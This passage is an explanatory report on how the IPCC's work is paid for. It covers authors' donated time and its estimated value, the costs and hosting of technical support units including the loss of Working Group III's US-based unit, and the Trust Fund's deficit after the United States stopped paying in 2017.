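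Canada thought a donor policy could deal with the risk by denying outside funders any say over the work programme. A similar body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), took this approach in its draft financial rules. IPBES opened its fund to companies and foundations on the understanding that their money would not direct its work. Such a rule addresses direct influence, but critics can still point to a donor's name.

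UN and development funds seemed safer, but the United Kingdom advised against approaching the two most obvious ones, the Green Climate Fund and the Global Environment Facility. Both give money only to accredited organisations, and the Green Climate Fund finances projects, not secretariats or travel.

### What the Panel decided

The Panel debated the options in Montreal in September 2017. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 September 2017* (2017) records that the United States, South Africa and Saudi Arabia favoured voluntary contributions, while Mali, Bolivia and Benin preferred mandatory ones. The latter three would each have owed the minimum of CHF 1,667. None of them appears in the table of donors, though Mali said it would contribute through WMO. Many governments were willing to consider some outside money, but others wanted governments to remain the only funders.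 The Panel chose none of the options and extended the task group's mandate.

The task group then asked governments to rank eight sources of funding. Of the 22 governments that replied, 15 ranked larger voluntary contributions first (IPCC, 2018). Four of those 15 (Brazil, Indonesia, Iran and Mali) have never appeared in the table of donors. Only Mongolia and Sweden ranked assessed contributions first, and no government ranked private companies higher than third.

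By March 2018 new pledges had eased the immediate shortage, but the Panel agreed that it still needed a longer-term solution. That October it asked the Secretariat to draw up terms for an outside consultant. The IPCC (2019) proposed that an expert spend six to twelve months studying new sources of money, including philanthropy and the private sector, for a fee of at most about USD 137,000.

In Kyoto in May 2019, the United States, Sweden and Switzerland raised questions about the scope, necessity and funding of the consultant's work. According to the IPCC's session report (2019), the plenary saw no further need for the work, and the Panel set aside no money for it. Instead, the Panel encouraged members to maintain or increase their support, make multi-year pledges and start contributing if they had never done so (IPCC, *Decisions adopted by the Panel*, 2019). The Secretariat made the same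 three requests to governments in March 2026, after contributions had fallen again.

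## Authors whose employers pay for their time

The Trust Fund pays for some authors' travel but not for any author's working hours. Authors' salaries come from universities, government laboratories, research institutes and, less often, companies and non-governmental organisations. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, a network of science academies, calls the authors volunteers who are "often supported by" their employers. But a salary covers an author's IPCC work only if the employer treats it as part of the job. Otherwise the author does it on top of a full workload.

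### How scientists become authors

For AR7's three main reports, governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people and the Bureau picked 664 of them, or 18 per cent, according to the IPCC (2025). The IPCC was more selective for the special report on cities, choosing 97 experts from 1,201 nominations. Future Earth, an international research network, nominated 27 people for AR7, five of whom were selected.

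Nominations depend a good deal on the national focal point. Some rich countries run open calls, workshops and expert committees to find candidates. In an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, only half of the focal points in developing countries and economies in transition had nominated anyone, compared with over 90 per cent in developed countries. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that their focal points sometimes did not know who the best researchers were, or gave more weight to politics than to qualifications.

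TSU staff then help the Bureau compare nominees, using measures such as publications and citation counts, and adjust the list for region, gender and experience. Citation counts favour people at well-funded institutions who publish in English, and the adjustments partly correct for this bias.

### What each kind of author does

Coordinating lead authors have the heaviest job. A chapter usually has two or three, and they turn material from the whole team into one coherent text, settle overlaps with other chapters and often help to draft the summary for policymakers. Many find they are also managing people. One said in the Working Group I survey described below that team building had taken a surprising amount of effort.

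Working Group I had 12 to 15 lead authors per chapter. The IPCC's *Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors* (2024) calls their task "a demanding one". Review editors check how a chapter's team handles comments and make sure the chapter reflects real controversies, but the lead authors have the final say on content.

Contributing authors do not attend the author meetings. Working Group I had 615 of them in AR6, but 135 were its own coordinating lead authors or lead authors helping with other chapters, and 41 came from the other two working groups. That leaves about 440 outsiders. The official citation of a report names the coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, but not the contributing authors.

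Chapter scientists are assistants who work mainly for the coordinating lead authors. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning* (2025) describes them as giving technical and logistical support. After the report is approved, volunteers, including some authors, proofread the translations, according to the IPCC's *Progress Report AR6 WGI* (2022).

### Where the AR7 authors come from

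The 664 people come from 111 countries. For the first time, more than half of a full assessment's authors come from developing countries and economies in transition. The table uses the IPCC's figures for the teams it appointed in each cycle, with head counts calculated from its percentages.

| | AR5 | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 829 | 721 | 664 |
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 37% (about 307) | 44% (about 317) | 51% (about 339) |
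| Developed countries | 63% (about 522) | 56% (about 404) | 49% (about 325) |

The first group's share of authors rose mostly because the IPCC appointed fewer people from developed countries. Between AR5 and AR7, the first group gained about 32 authors, while developed countries lost almost 200.

Authors' nationality can also differ from their place of work, which matters more in determining who pays them. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found that a record 42 per cent of AR7 authors work at institutions in the global south. Half of the authors are citizens of global south countries, so about 50 more come from the south than work there. Northern employers pay the other 58 per cent of the team. Eco-Business's republished version of the analysis ranks the United Kingdom first with 59 authors and the United States second with 55.

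### How many hours an author gives

No whole author team seems to have recorded its hours for a study. The closest to an official estimate is from 2010, when the IPCC told potential nominees for the fifth assessment to expect several months of work over the cycle, with the heaviest periods towards the end.

Press accounts are vaguer. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, based partly on an interview with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, says AR7's researchers volunteer "hundreds of hours". Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free* reports that two AR6 authors, Piers Forster and Joeri Rogelj, spent hundreds of hours just in virtual meetings. That cycle was unusual because months of calls replaced week-long in-person meetings during the pandemic. Some authors also hold several roles at once. In Eco-Business' podcast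 *Relentless work, for no money*, Rodel Lasco, an AR6 author from the Philippines, describes coordinating a chapter on food and ecosystem products while also helping to draft the summary for policymakers.

*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed evidence about workload. Its 80 questions went to all 234 authors and review editors in early 2022, and 152 of them (65 per cent) replied. It describes how heavy the work was but doesn't count hours. The authors first met in June 2018, and many were still checking text in July 2022, almost a year after governments had approved the report. The replies probably understate the difficulties, because authors who had dropped out were unlikely to answer. African scientists made up 9 per cent of the team but only 3 per cent of respondents.

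*The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle* (Day and Meadows, 2026) reports similar findings from semi-structured interviews with authors from all three working groups. Interviewees linked their lack of time to the size of the literature and the difficulty of working in teams spread across the world.

The InterAcademy Council's committee heard from more than 400 people and measured authors' workload by the number of review comments rather than hours. Drafts of the fourth assessment had received 90,000 comments. The committee recommended that authors reply in detail only to the most important comments, briefly to other substantive ones, and not at all to editorial ones. More than a decade later, Working Group I's authors were still complaining that they had to answer every comment in writing and merge their replies from separate Excel spreadsheets. The rule may have survived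 because it costs the IPCC almost nothing. If the IPCC paid its authors by the hour, it would have had to budget for about 78,000 written replies.

### What the donated time is worth

A rough value for the time comes from multiplying four numbers:

authors × share of a working year × years × annual salary cost

Only the first is known. For the others, the table below uses an assumed working year of 1,800 hours and an assumed drafting period of three to four years, in line with the dates for Working Group I. It uses separate salary costs, including benefits, for employers in the global north and south, weighted 58 to 42 following Tandon's figures. The salaries are illustrative round numbers.

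| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 664 | 664 | 664 |
| Share of each working year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Years | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Hours per author | 270 | 630 | 1,440 |
| Salary cost in the north, CHF | 110,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Salary cost in the south, CHF | 40,000 | 55,000 | 80,000 |
| Weighted average, rounded, CHF | 80,000 | 110,000 | 150,000 |
| Working years given | 100 | 232 | 531 |
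| Value, CHF million | 8 | 26 | 80 |

The middle case is about four months per author, which fits the IPCC's "several months". The low case is close to the minimum possible. Four five-day author meetings take 160 hours, and Working Group I received nearly 400 comments for each author who had to answer them. Answering those at 15 minutes each takes another 100 hours, so the low case leaves 10 hours over three years to read the literature and write the chapter.

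The Trust Fund spends around CHF 7 million a year, or CHF 42 million over a six-year cycle. The donated time is worth about a fifth of that six-year total in the low case, three-fifths in the middle case and almost twice the total in the high case. It would equal the fund's spending if each author gave just under seven months. The core authors' time is therefore worth roughly as much as the fund spends, within a factor of about two if the low case is set aside, and probably not ten times as much.

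These figures leave out several groups. AR6 had at least 1,644 contributing authors. If each gave 80 hours, that would add about CHF 8 million at the middle salary. Reviewers wrote 199,637 comments on the three reports, and at 15 minutes per comment their time would add CHF 3 million. The total would then be about CHF 37 million, not counting Bureau members, chapter scientists or special report authors.

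Other factors would lower the estimate. It counts review editors the same as lead authors, although they do less work. Researchers would also read much of the literature anyway, so employers lose less than the full value of the hours. Salaries measure what employers give up rather than what the work is worth to the report. An hour from a scientist in Nairobi costs less than one from a scientist in Zurich, and may be harder to replace.

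### Why employers and scientists agree to it

Scientists benefit from serving as authors because they survey a whole field alongside some of its leading researchers and learn early where the gaps are. Some write grant proposals or papers to address those gaps, and occasionally a paper is ready in time for the same report to cite it. Authors also make contacts for later projects, and in physical climate science the title of coordinating lead author is prestigious.

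The professional rewards of IPCC authorship vary by discipline and country. Economists who worked on the first two assessments got little credit, because their field rewarded articles in a few leading journals. Early research on India found that its funding agencies valued IPCC authorship less than those in Europe and North America did. In Brazil, authorship could lead to well-paid consulting. Scientists who take part usually publish less of their own research, and some become targets of personal attacks.

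Employers share in the prestige. When the IPCC announced AR7's authors, CICERO (2025), a climate research institute in Oslo, advertised its six authors and one review editor, and noted that more than 20 of its researchers had held leading roles over the years. For an institute that competes for climate research money, such publicity is worth a few months of a scientist's time. Governments also pay for some of the time, by employing scientists in their own laboratories or supporting the authors they nominate. In the third and fourth assessments, about 45 per cent of authors worked for government agencies and laboratories, slightly more than worked for universities.

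An author whose career depends on a national government may find it hard to ignore that government's views. In AR6, authors working on the mitigation summary were more likely to accept a government's comment when they came from the same country. Survey evidence suggests they were thinking of their careers and had not come under direct pressure. Paying authors from a common fund would reduce this influence only slightly, since they would still return to the same employers afterwards.

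### Who cannot afford to take part

The arrangement suits a professor with a light teaching load, an assistant and a good library much better than a lecturer with four courses and a second job. In some countries pay is low enough that academics rely on consultancy income, which they forgo in the weeks they give to the IPCC. Coordinating lead authors in rich countries often have a research assistant, paid for by a government or university, to search the literature, but those in other countries rarely do.

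Some authors stop contributing partway through. Connors and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, which might include other commitments, a new job or a sense of being unwelcome. The remaining authors had to take on the missing work. The IPCC can replace an author, usually with someone of similar expertise from the same region, but it has little established practice for handling authors who gradually stop contributing.

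Experienced authors have disagreed about what such gaps mean. One coordinating lead author complained that half the lead authors on a chapter of the fourth assessment "were not competent", and blamed appointments made for political balance. Others think the gaps reflect differences in resources that look like differences in ability. An author who cannot open a paper, misses calls because the connection fails or has to argue in a third language will seem to have less to offer. Both explanations may be true of particular people. But the coordinating lead author treated competence as fixed, when much of what a chapter needs from an author is time and access, which money can buy.

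Only 3 per cent of those who answered the question in the Working Group I survey had used UNEP's library service, which provides access to journals. Most said their own institutions gave them enough access. A few described severe problems and found the service hard to use or short of journals. The survey may have missed the people with the greatest need.

Contributing authors are less regionally balanced than selected authors because no rules on balance apply to them and their travel is not paid. Chapter teams recruit them informally, often from among colleagues. African scientists were 9 per cent of Working Group I's selected authors but 2 per cent of its contributing authors. The shares for European scientists were 39 and 53 per cent. The United States supplied 105 contributing authors and the United Kingdom 79, while China, the developing country with the most, supplied 26. About 11 of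 the roughly 13,500 works the report cites are in a language other than English.

Online meetings save travel money but do not remove the inequality. About 89 per cent of authors from developed countries who answered the question saw benefits in virtual working worth keeping, compared with 66 per cent of those from developing countries. One coordinating lead author from the South-West Pacific blamed late-night calls for a decline in health.

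Women's participation has changed faster. The first assessment, in 1990, had about 100 authors, fewer than a tenth of them women, and none of those women worked on the physical science volume, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Women made up 33 per cent of the authors selected for AR6 and 46 per cent for AR7, and they are a majority on the cities report. In AR6, women were 27 per cent of British authors, 35 per cent of Americans and 59 per cent of Spaniards, according to climatechange.ie's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*.

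Authors who are appointed do not always have influence. Respondents to the Working Group I survey said that "big egos" dominated one discussion and that Western Europeans dominated the drafting of the summary. Working Group I had tried to prevent this with training in inclusive meetings, starting at its second author meeting. Respondents mostly welcomed the training, but Connors and colleagues concluded that it needed to go further.

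### What the IPCC has done about it

The IPCC's main remedy is to fund travel, and the rising number of lead authors from poorer countries suggests that this helps. But travel money doesn't support authors during the months between meetings.

Chapter scientists help with those months of work. One European coordinating lead author said of the two on their chapter, "I don't think we could have done it without them", and asked the IPCC to find money for them in future. The role still had no formal guidelines in AR6. The Wellcome Trust's programme to recruit chapter scientists from developing countries should widen access to a job that often leads to authorship later. The IPCC's scholarships similarly train people who might become authors in a decade or two.

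*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written for the founders of a proposed scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance, recommends support that lets participants build up expertise over several years. None of the IPCC's measures supports authors' working time in this way. In the middle case above, paying southern employers for the hours of all their AR7 authors, about 279 people, would cost CHF 5.4 million over the cycle. That is only CHF 0.9 million a year, or 13 per cent of the fund's current annual spending, but the fund is already running down its reserves and is unlikely to take this on.

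The delay in agreeing AR7's timetable has made matters worse for authors with little support. A department head can more easily release someone for a fixed period than for an open-ended one. Skea acknowledged to Inside Climate News that researchers find it harder to plan when they do not know the deadlines. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author, thought the uncertainty could shut out researchers from the global south in particular. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that AR7 authors warned about both the timelines and the shortage of money in an open letter in November 2026.

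### How US scientists take part now

Until February 2025, the US State Department nominated American scientists and helped selected authors travel to meetings. NASA also stopped one of its people from attending an IPCC session in China, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025).

The IPCC's rules offered a way round the first problem, because observer organisations, as well as governments, can nominate authors. In March 2025, ten American universities, colleges and research institutions with observer status, including Princeton, Yale, Rutgers and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large scientific society, hosts it. Less than a month before the call for AR7 closed, AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) announced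 an online portal where any US researcher could apply for nomination.

The alliance nominated more than 280 people that April. In December it nominated 33 more for the methodology report on carbon dioxide removal and carbon capture, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. It also runs webinars on how to review drafts. When the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, the alliance said that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would continue as authors, review editors and committee members. That is more than the 55 authors given above because it covers more roles.

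The number of US authors still fell from 74 in AR6, when it was the highest of any country, and the United Kingdom now has more. The US government's withdrawal may explain only part of the fall, because the two counts may not assign nationality in the same way and the IPCC was already reducing the number of authors from rich countries.

Travel funding is harder to replace than nominations. The Trust Fund does not normally pay for authors from developed countries, so the AGU and the alliance have raised money. At the IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 a journey, sending 55 authors to four meetings each would cost CHF 880,000. Some scientists would pay for their own travel. Gurney, who attended an author meeting in Osaka, told Inside Climate News, "if I had to self-fund, I would" (*Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*).

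Salaries have been the steadiest part of the arrangement, at least for university staff, whose employers kept paying them as before. Government scientists are in a weaker position. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, has supplied more IPCC authors over six assessments than any other institution. The alliance can nominate NOAA's scientists but cannot give them permission to go.

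## Technical support units paid for by host governments

IPCC authors write during hours that their employers pay for. Four technical support units (TSUs), one for each working group and one for the inventories task force, book the authors' meetings, collect their drafts and turn them into published volumes. Together, the TSUs probably cost about as much each year as the Trust Fund spends.

### What a unit does

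Under the functions that the IPCC (2012) adopted, the Secretariat serves the Panel as a whole, while each TSU works for its own co-chairs and Bureau members. In practice, their work overlaps. The Secretariat prepared 26 documents for a single Panel session with help from the TSUs, the co-chairs and others, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026).

Much of a unit's work is event management. Working Group III's unit led the search for a venue for the December 2024 meeting, attended by about 280 people, where experts drafted the outlines of all three AR7 reports. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2024) describes how the unit's staff in Malaysia looked at 23 venues in Kuala Lumpur, seriously considered 12 and started a bidding process with three. The head of the unit then flew out to inspect the chosen hotel. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III*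 (2025), staff were in touch with the Secretariat every day during the preparations and met the other units every two weeks.

Selecting authors also takes a lot of clerical work in a short time. Nominations for AR7 closed on 17 April 2025. By 21 April, Easter Monday, Working Group III's unit had compiled 1,211 nominations, produced statistics on them and mapped the nominees' expertise against a list of keywords, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). The group's Bureau members then had almost six weeks to rank the candidates.

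Once the authors start writing, the unit collects their chapters and keeps the schedule. The IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2026) records that the group's 15 chapter teams sent the unit their first rough text, the "zero order draft", in time for an internal review that opened on 23 February 2026. By then, staff were working on the agenda for a second author meeting, planned for Riyadh in May. PINA reported that by June the group had held its meeting online and hoped to meet in person in September.

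A TSU is busiest during the review rounds. Working Group I received 78,007 comments on its AR6 report, or about 4,600 for each of the 17 people in its TSU. Authors write the replies, but the unit sends each comment to the right chapter, follows up on missing replies and prepares the comments and replies for publication. Later it edits the text, checks figures and references, and builds the website. It also sorts governments' written comments on the summary for policymakers before the approval session. After publication, the unit helps deal with reported errors.

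Some staff also work on the science. In the book chapter *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, Hughes describes interviewing a scientist from Working Group I's unit for the third assessment. The scientist had scheduled the work, run meetings and supported the chair. She was also an author of the technical summary and had been "making sure the science is ok". Hughes concludes that the units have more day-to-day contact with an assessment than anyone else in the IPCC.

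### How hosting follows an election

Each working group usually has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The developed country normally hosts the technical support unit (TSU), so the election of co-chairs also determines who will pay for it, as Hughes explains in *A New Assessment Cycle*. A rich country that wants one of its scientists to lead a working group therefore has to be willing to pay for an office for most of a decade. No rule sets the unit's size or how much the government must spend on it.

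In AR7, each unit has a second host, in the other co-chair's country. The table is based on the IPCC's list of in-kind contributions for the first half of 2025, with later changes taken from Working Group III's reports.

| Unit | Developed-country host | Second host | Other locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | France | China | – |
| Working Group II | Netherlands | Singapore | – |
| Working Group III | United States, until February 2025 | Malaysia | Germany, Luxembourg |
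| Inventories task force | Japan | Pakistan | – |

More governments now contribute to technical support units than in the last cycle. The IPCC (2020) thanked seven for supporting units in AR6: France, Germany, India, Japan, Peru, South Africa and the United Kingdom. By October 2025 the corresponding list had twelve governments, including Australia, New Zealand and Norway, which host no unit in AR7.

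Few countries have hosted a main office. Hughes counts eight that have ever hosted a TSU, though this figure seems to leave out the smaller offices in developing countries. Those offices often need money from elsewhere. Malaysia's, for example, is funded mostly by donor governments under a memorandum of agreement.

### What a unit costs

Few host governments publish what they spend on their units. Japan's spending on the inventories unit is visible because it passes through the Trust Fund. Japan paid CHF 990,930 in 2024, about four times what it gave to the common pool and equal to 18 per cent of the fund's spending that year.

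| Year | Japan's payment for the inventories unit, CHF |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,002,731 |
| 2014 | 1,247,856 |
| 2019 | 1,377,150 |
| 2021 | 1,244,850 |
| 2022 | 1,027,650 |
| 2023 | 980,850 |
| 2024 | 990,930 |

Japan paid an average of CHF 1.21 million a year from 2014 to 2024. The fall in payments after 2021 probably has more to do with exchange rates than with policy, since the yen lost much of its value against the franc and the payments from 2017 to 2023 are all consistent with a flat sum of around 150 million yen. The fall would hardly affect a unit whose staff and rent are in Japan, except when it buys things in francs.

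The inventories unit is not fully representative of the others because it maintains software and a database for national officials between reports, while a working group's unit grows and shrinks with the assessment. Japan may also cover some costs directly.

*NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025), a reposted news report, reports that the Biden administration had committed roughly USD 1.5 million to a technical support unit for Working Group III. How many years this was meant to cover is unclear. At an assumed USD 200,000 per person, including overheads, the unit's five staff in Washington would have cost USD 1 million a year, so the money would have lasted about eighteen months.

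Staff numbers give another estimate of the cost. Working Group III's unit had 10 people early in the current cycle and planned to hire three more. Working Group I's unit had 17 when the group published its AR6 report. If each person costs CHF 100,000 to CHF 150,000 a year, a unit of 10 to 17 people costs CHF 1.0 million to CHF 2.6 million a year. Japan's payment is at the bottom of that range.

Four such units would cost CHF 4 million to CHF 10 million a year. The Trust Fund spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025. The fund's spending may therefore cover only half of the cash cost of running the IPCC, not counting the authors' time.

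### How Working Group III lost its unit

In July 2023 the Panel elected Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, and Joy Pereira of Malaysia to lead Working Group III. They decided to split their TSU among three places. The main office was in Washington, inside the US Global Change Research Program, the federal programme that coordinates American climate research. A team in Asheville, North Carolina, with long experience with the US government's climate assessments, was on call for editing, graphics, data and web work. The third office was at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, a public university.

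The United States was providing the main office, most of the staff and part of the money for the unit's work in Malaysia. The fifth and last member of the Washington team arrived in September 2024. In January 2025 the co-chairs reported that three more appointments in Malaysia would complete the unit.

The unit never reached that size. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that NASA terminated the unit's contract a few days before the Panel met in Hangzhou in late February 2025. The contract staff could neither travel to China nor continue supporting the IPCC. The administration also kept Calvin and other federal officials from attending.

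Nine of the unit's ten staff were US personnel, according to *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* (Merner, 2025), an observer's account of the session. A longtime IPCC contributor, speaking anonymously in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, called the units the "core machinery" of a working group. The decision left a third of the next assessment with no staff to compile it, according to the Washington Post's *How Trump Could Be Derailing A Major Global Climate Report* (Dance, 2025).

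In April NASA also cancelled its contract with ICF International, a consulting firm that supported the logistical work of the US programme that had housed the unit, Eos reported in *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025). The unit would therefore have had little to return to even if the US government had quickly reversed its decision.

NASA later fired Calvin, but she is still co-chair because the Panel elected her and NASA had no power to remove her. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said he saw "no route to her leaving that role", according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports*.

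The Malaysian office also survived, and so did American money for it. The CHF 904,508 earmarked for the office in the IPCC's 2025 budget came from these contributions:

- Australia, in 2025
- New Zealand, in 2024 and 2025
- Norway, in 2024 and 2025
- Sweden, in 2025
- the United States, in 2023 and 2024

In August, the IPCC (2025) had put the sum at CHF 620,575 in an earlier version of the same budget. The total comes from three years of contributions, so it is better read as a reserve for the office than as one year's running cost. In early 2025 the office had one administrator and some temporary help.

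The US contributions stayed in the budget because the United States had already paid them into the Trust Fund, and NASA could not take back cash that the WMO was holding in Geneva. NASA could end a contract at a few days' notice, so the advance payments gave the unit more protection than a much larger promise of staff in a government office.

The co-chairs replaced the lost staff slowly, in several countries. A head of science started in Germany in May 2025. Two operations posts followed in Luxembourg that August, but the co-chairs were still hiring for both in March 2026, more than a year after the cut. The Malaysian office advertised for a senior scientist in January 2025 and had one in place that October. The IPCC's reports on these appointments do not mention anyone from the Washington team returning or any further role for the Asheville team.

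Germany took in one senior member of Working Group III's scattered technical support unit and did not replace the Washington office. The IPCC lists Germany as a host of the unit for the first half of 2025, and the co-chairs have thanked its government for its support, but the only German post they have described is the head of science.

The other units also helped. Staff at Singapore Management University, where Working Group II has an office, now run Working Group III's author portal and online collaboration tools. Working Group I took the lead in organising the joint author meeting in Paris in December 2025. By March 2026 the co-chairs were also thanking Ireland and Singapore, and the United States for its earlier support.

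The staff losses have not visibly affected the report so far. The unit sorted its 1,211 nominations two months after losing most of its staff, and every chapter team delivered its first rough draft on time. These stages were lighter than a full review or an approval session, which the smaller unit has yet to go through. Working Group III's last report drew 59,212 review comments. The group has to finish the next one before the IPCC can complete a synthesis report that it plans to release by late 2029.

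### Whether hosts gain influence

A government that pays for a report's support staff might use them to shape the report. Host governments decide where a unit is based and have a large say in who works there. Working Group III's American staff worked within a federal programme, under a contract that a federal agency controlled.

The Panel has given less attention to hiring in the technical support units than to hiring in the Secretariat. In its 2012 decisions, it asked the IPCC's chair to take part in recruiting and appraising the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, whose salaries WMO and UNEP pay. The decisions set out what the units do but gave the chair no similar part in choosing their staff.

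Influence over the content is harder to establish. Hughes finds that host government officials are regularly in touch with unit staff about budgets and administration. Before and during Panel sessions, delegates are likely to ask the staff for information and for the working group's position. A host government therefore learns earlier than others how a report is developing and can use this to prepare its interventions. Hughes thinks the standing the host government gains from this lasts beyond the assessment cycle.

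Hughes also argues that co-chairs and their units steer an assessment through the experts and literature they already know. The developed-country co-chair has the most influence, with both authority over the emerging report and staff to carry out the work. This steering can happen without any instruction from a government, because a unit that draws on its own networks for workshop speakers or contributing authors will tend to favour people from the host country and its neighbours.

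The interviews behind these findings date from 2010 and 2011, before many of the current units existed. They are good evidence that hosting brings access and prestige, but they do not show that a host government has changed a scientific finding. There is little research on this question. Hughes points out that scholars of the IPCC have concentrated on scientists and governments and largely overlooked the TSUs, and makes a similar criticism in *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*.

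Several rules limit the influence a host government could have through its unit. The unit's staff compile nominations, but Bureau members from different regions choose the authors. In Working Group III's selection for AR7, each Bureau member ranked the nominees independently before the members discussed them. The head of a unit sits on the IPCC's Executive Committee only as an adviser. Each unit must also help carry out the IPCC's conflict of interest policy.

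The three rounds of review and the line-by-line approval also help protect against influence by the host government. If its staff added a sentence to the summary that favoured the host, the sentence would stay only if every other government at the approval session accepted it.

These safeguards work best for text that many people read closely. They are weaker for the choice of workshop topics, the order of an agenda or the selection of informal contributors, which are not formally reviewed. They also do not protect against a host withdrawing, which has done more damage in AR7 than any known attempt to influence a draft. Splitting a unit between countries is the best defence so far.

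Splitting a technical support unit between countries also creates problems. A small team spread from Luxembourg to Kuala Lumpur has few working hours in common, depends on several employers, and has more donors to thank and report to.

### Meetings, data and seconded staff

Governments also help by hosting meetings. In the current cycle, Kenya, Norway and France have hosted author meetings in Mombasa, Oslo and Paris, and Peru supported the Panel's session in Lima. WMO provided the rooms for a Bureau session in Geneva. Norway shared the cost of the Kuala Lumpur scoping meeting, where volunteers from a Malaysian university helped.

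Governments that give little cash can contribute by hosting. Saudi Arabia offered to host Working Group III's Riyadh meeting. China co-hosts a technical support unit and also pays for a junior professional officer in the Secretariat.

The Data Distribution Centre depends almost entirely on help from its four host countries. The Asheville team had been helping to plan how the IPCC would look after AR7's data, so the end of US support for Working Group III's unit affected this work too. The IPCC's 2026 budget includes no money for the centre, which leaves the IPCC with little means of its own to replace a host that leaves.

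Nobody has a full account of what this support is worth. The IPCC's list of in-kind contributions gives the contributor and the type of help but no values, and it is incomplete. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) reports that ten governments, including France, India, Ghana and China, pointed out omissions when the Secretariat presented its 2025 list in Lima.

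## How the fund survived the United States cut of 2017

The loss of a large cash donor shows immediately in the Trust Fund's accounts, while the withdrawal of a host government barely shows. In 2016 the fund recorded contributions of CHF 4.38 million, according to the IPCC, including CHF 1.96 million (45 per cent) from the United States. In 2017 the United States gave nothing, but total contributions still rose to CHF 4.6 million because the other donors gave almost twice as much as in 2016.

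### A deficit older than the cut

The IPCC was short of money well before the United States stopped paying. Its trust fund's cash balance fell from CHF 13.4 million in 2010 to CHF 6.5 million at the end of 2015 and CHF 5.8 million in January 2017. The Panel had budgeted CHF 7.09 million for 2016. It spent less than that, roughly CHF 5.1 million judging by the fall in the balance, but still more than it took in.

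Donors had built up this reserve in the 1990s and early 2000s by giving more than the IPCC spent. Thelma Krug and Youba Sokona, co-chairs of the task group on financial stability, wrote in the IPCC's August 2017 report on its finances that the savings had encouraged the organisation "to tolerate a slowly deteriorating financial position". The number of contributors in each two-year period fell from 35 in 2008–2009 to 24 in 2014–2015, which the task group blamed mainly on the financial crisis.

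The IPCC's workload was growing at the same time. For AR6, governments had asked for three special reports and a methodology report on top of the usual volumes, and the IPCC put the Trust Fund's share of the cost at CHF 54.9 million for 2016 to 2022. The most expensive year would be 2019, at CHF 8.9 million, twice what donors had given in 2016. The Panel requested a fundraising campaign in April 2016 and set up the task group in March 2017.

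### When the reserves would run out

In its worst case, the task group assumed that income would fall to CHF 2.6 million a year. Even this was slightly more than the CHF 2.42 million that all the donors other than the United States had given in 2016. The budget for 2017 was CHF 8.34 million, so the fund would have been CHF 5.7 million short and would have used up almost its whole reserve by the end of the year. It would then have faced a similar gap in 2018 with nothing to cover it. In the IPCC's July fundraising report, the Secretariat's chart for the rest of the cycle showed a cumulative deficit of more than CHF 25 million by 2022.

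In the first half of 2017, the fund received CHF 0.99 million and spent CHF 2.37 million, according to the IPCC.

But the projections assumed that the IPCC would spend its whole budget, and it usually spends less. That autumn, one government pointed out that actual spending ran almost 25 per cent below budget. The table below repeats the calculation with and without that correction, starting from CHF 5.8 million in January 2017 and using the IPCC's yearly budgets. It also shows what would have happened if the United States had kept paying and income had stayed at the 2016 level.

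| Yearly income | Spending | Reserve runs out | Balance at end of 2022, CHF million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 2.6 million, no US money | Full budget | January 2018 | −26 |
| CHF 2.6 million, no US money | 75% of budget | Mid-2018 | −14 |
| CHF 4.4 million, as in 2016 | Full budget | Mid-2018 | −16 |
| CHF 4.4 million, as in 2016 | 75% of budget | Late 2019 | −4 |

The reserve runs out in all four cases. At realistic spending, it runs out in late 2019 with the American money and in mid-2018, a little over a year earlier, without it. Both dates fall more than a year before the main AR6 reports were due.

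### The United States stops paying

The US budget enacted for 2017 contained no money for the IPCC. Brenda Ekwurzel, a climate scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reported at the time that the State Department had requested none for 2018 either. The summary of the House of Representatives' 2018 foreign operations bill listed the IPCC among "controversial or unnecessary programs" that would get no funding. The United States had been giving about USD 2 million a year.

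Contributions to the IPCC are voluntary, so the United States broke no rule by stopping its own. It continued to take part in the Panel's financial work, and at the next session it was one of four core members of the Financial Task Team, along with Germany, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

### The UN climate convention tries to end its payment

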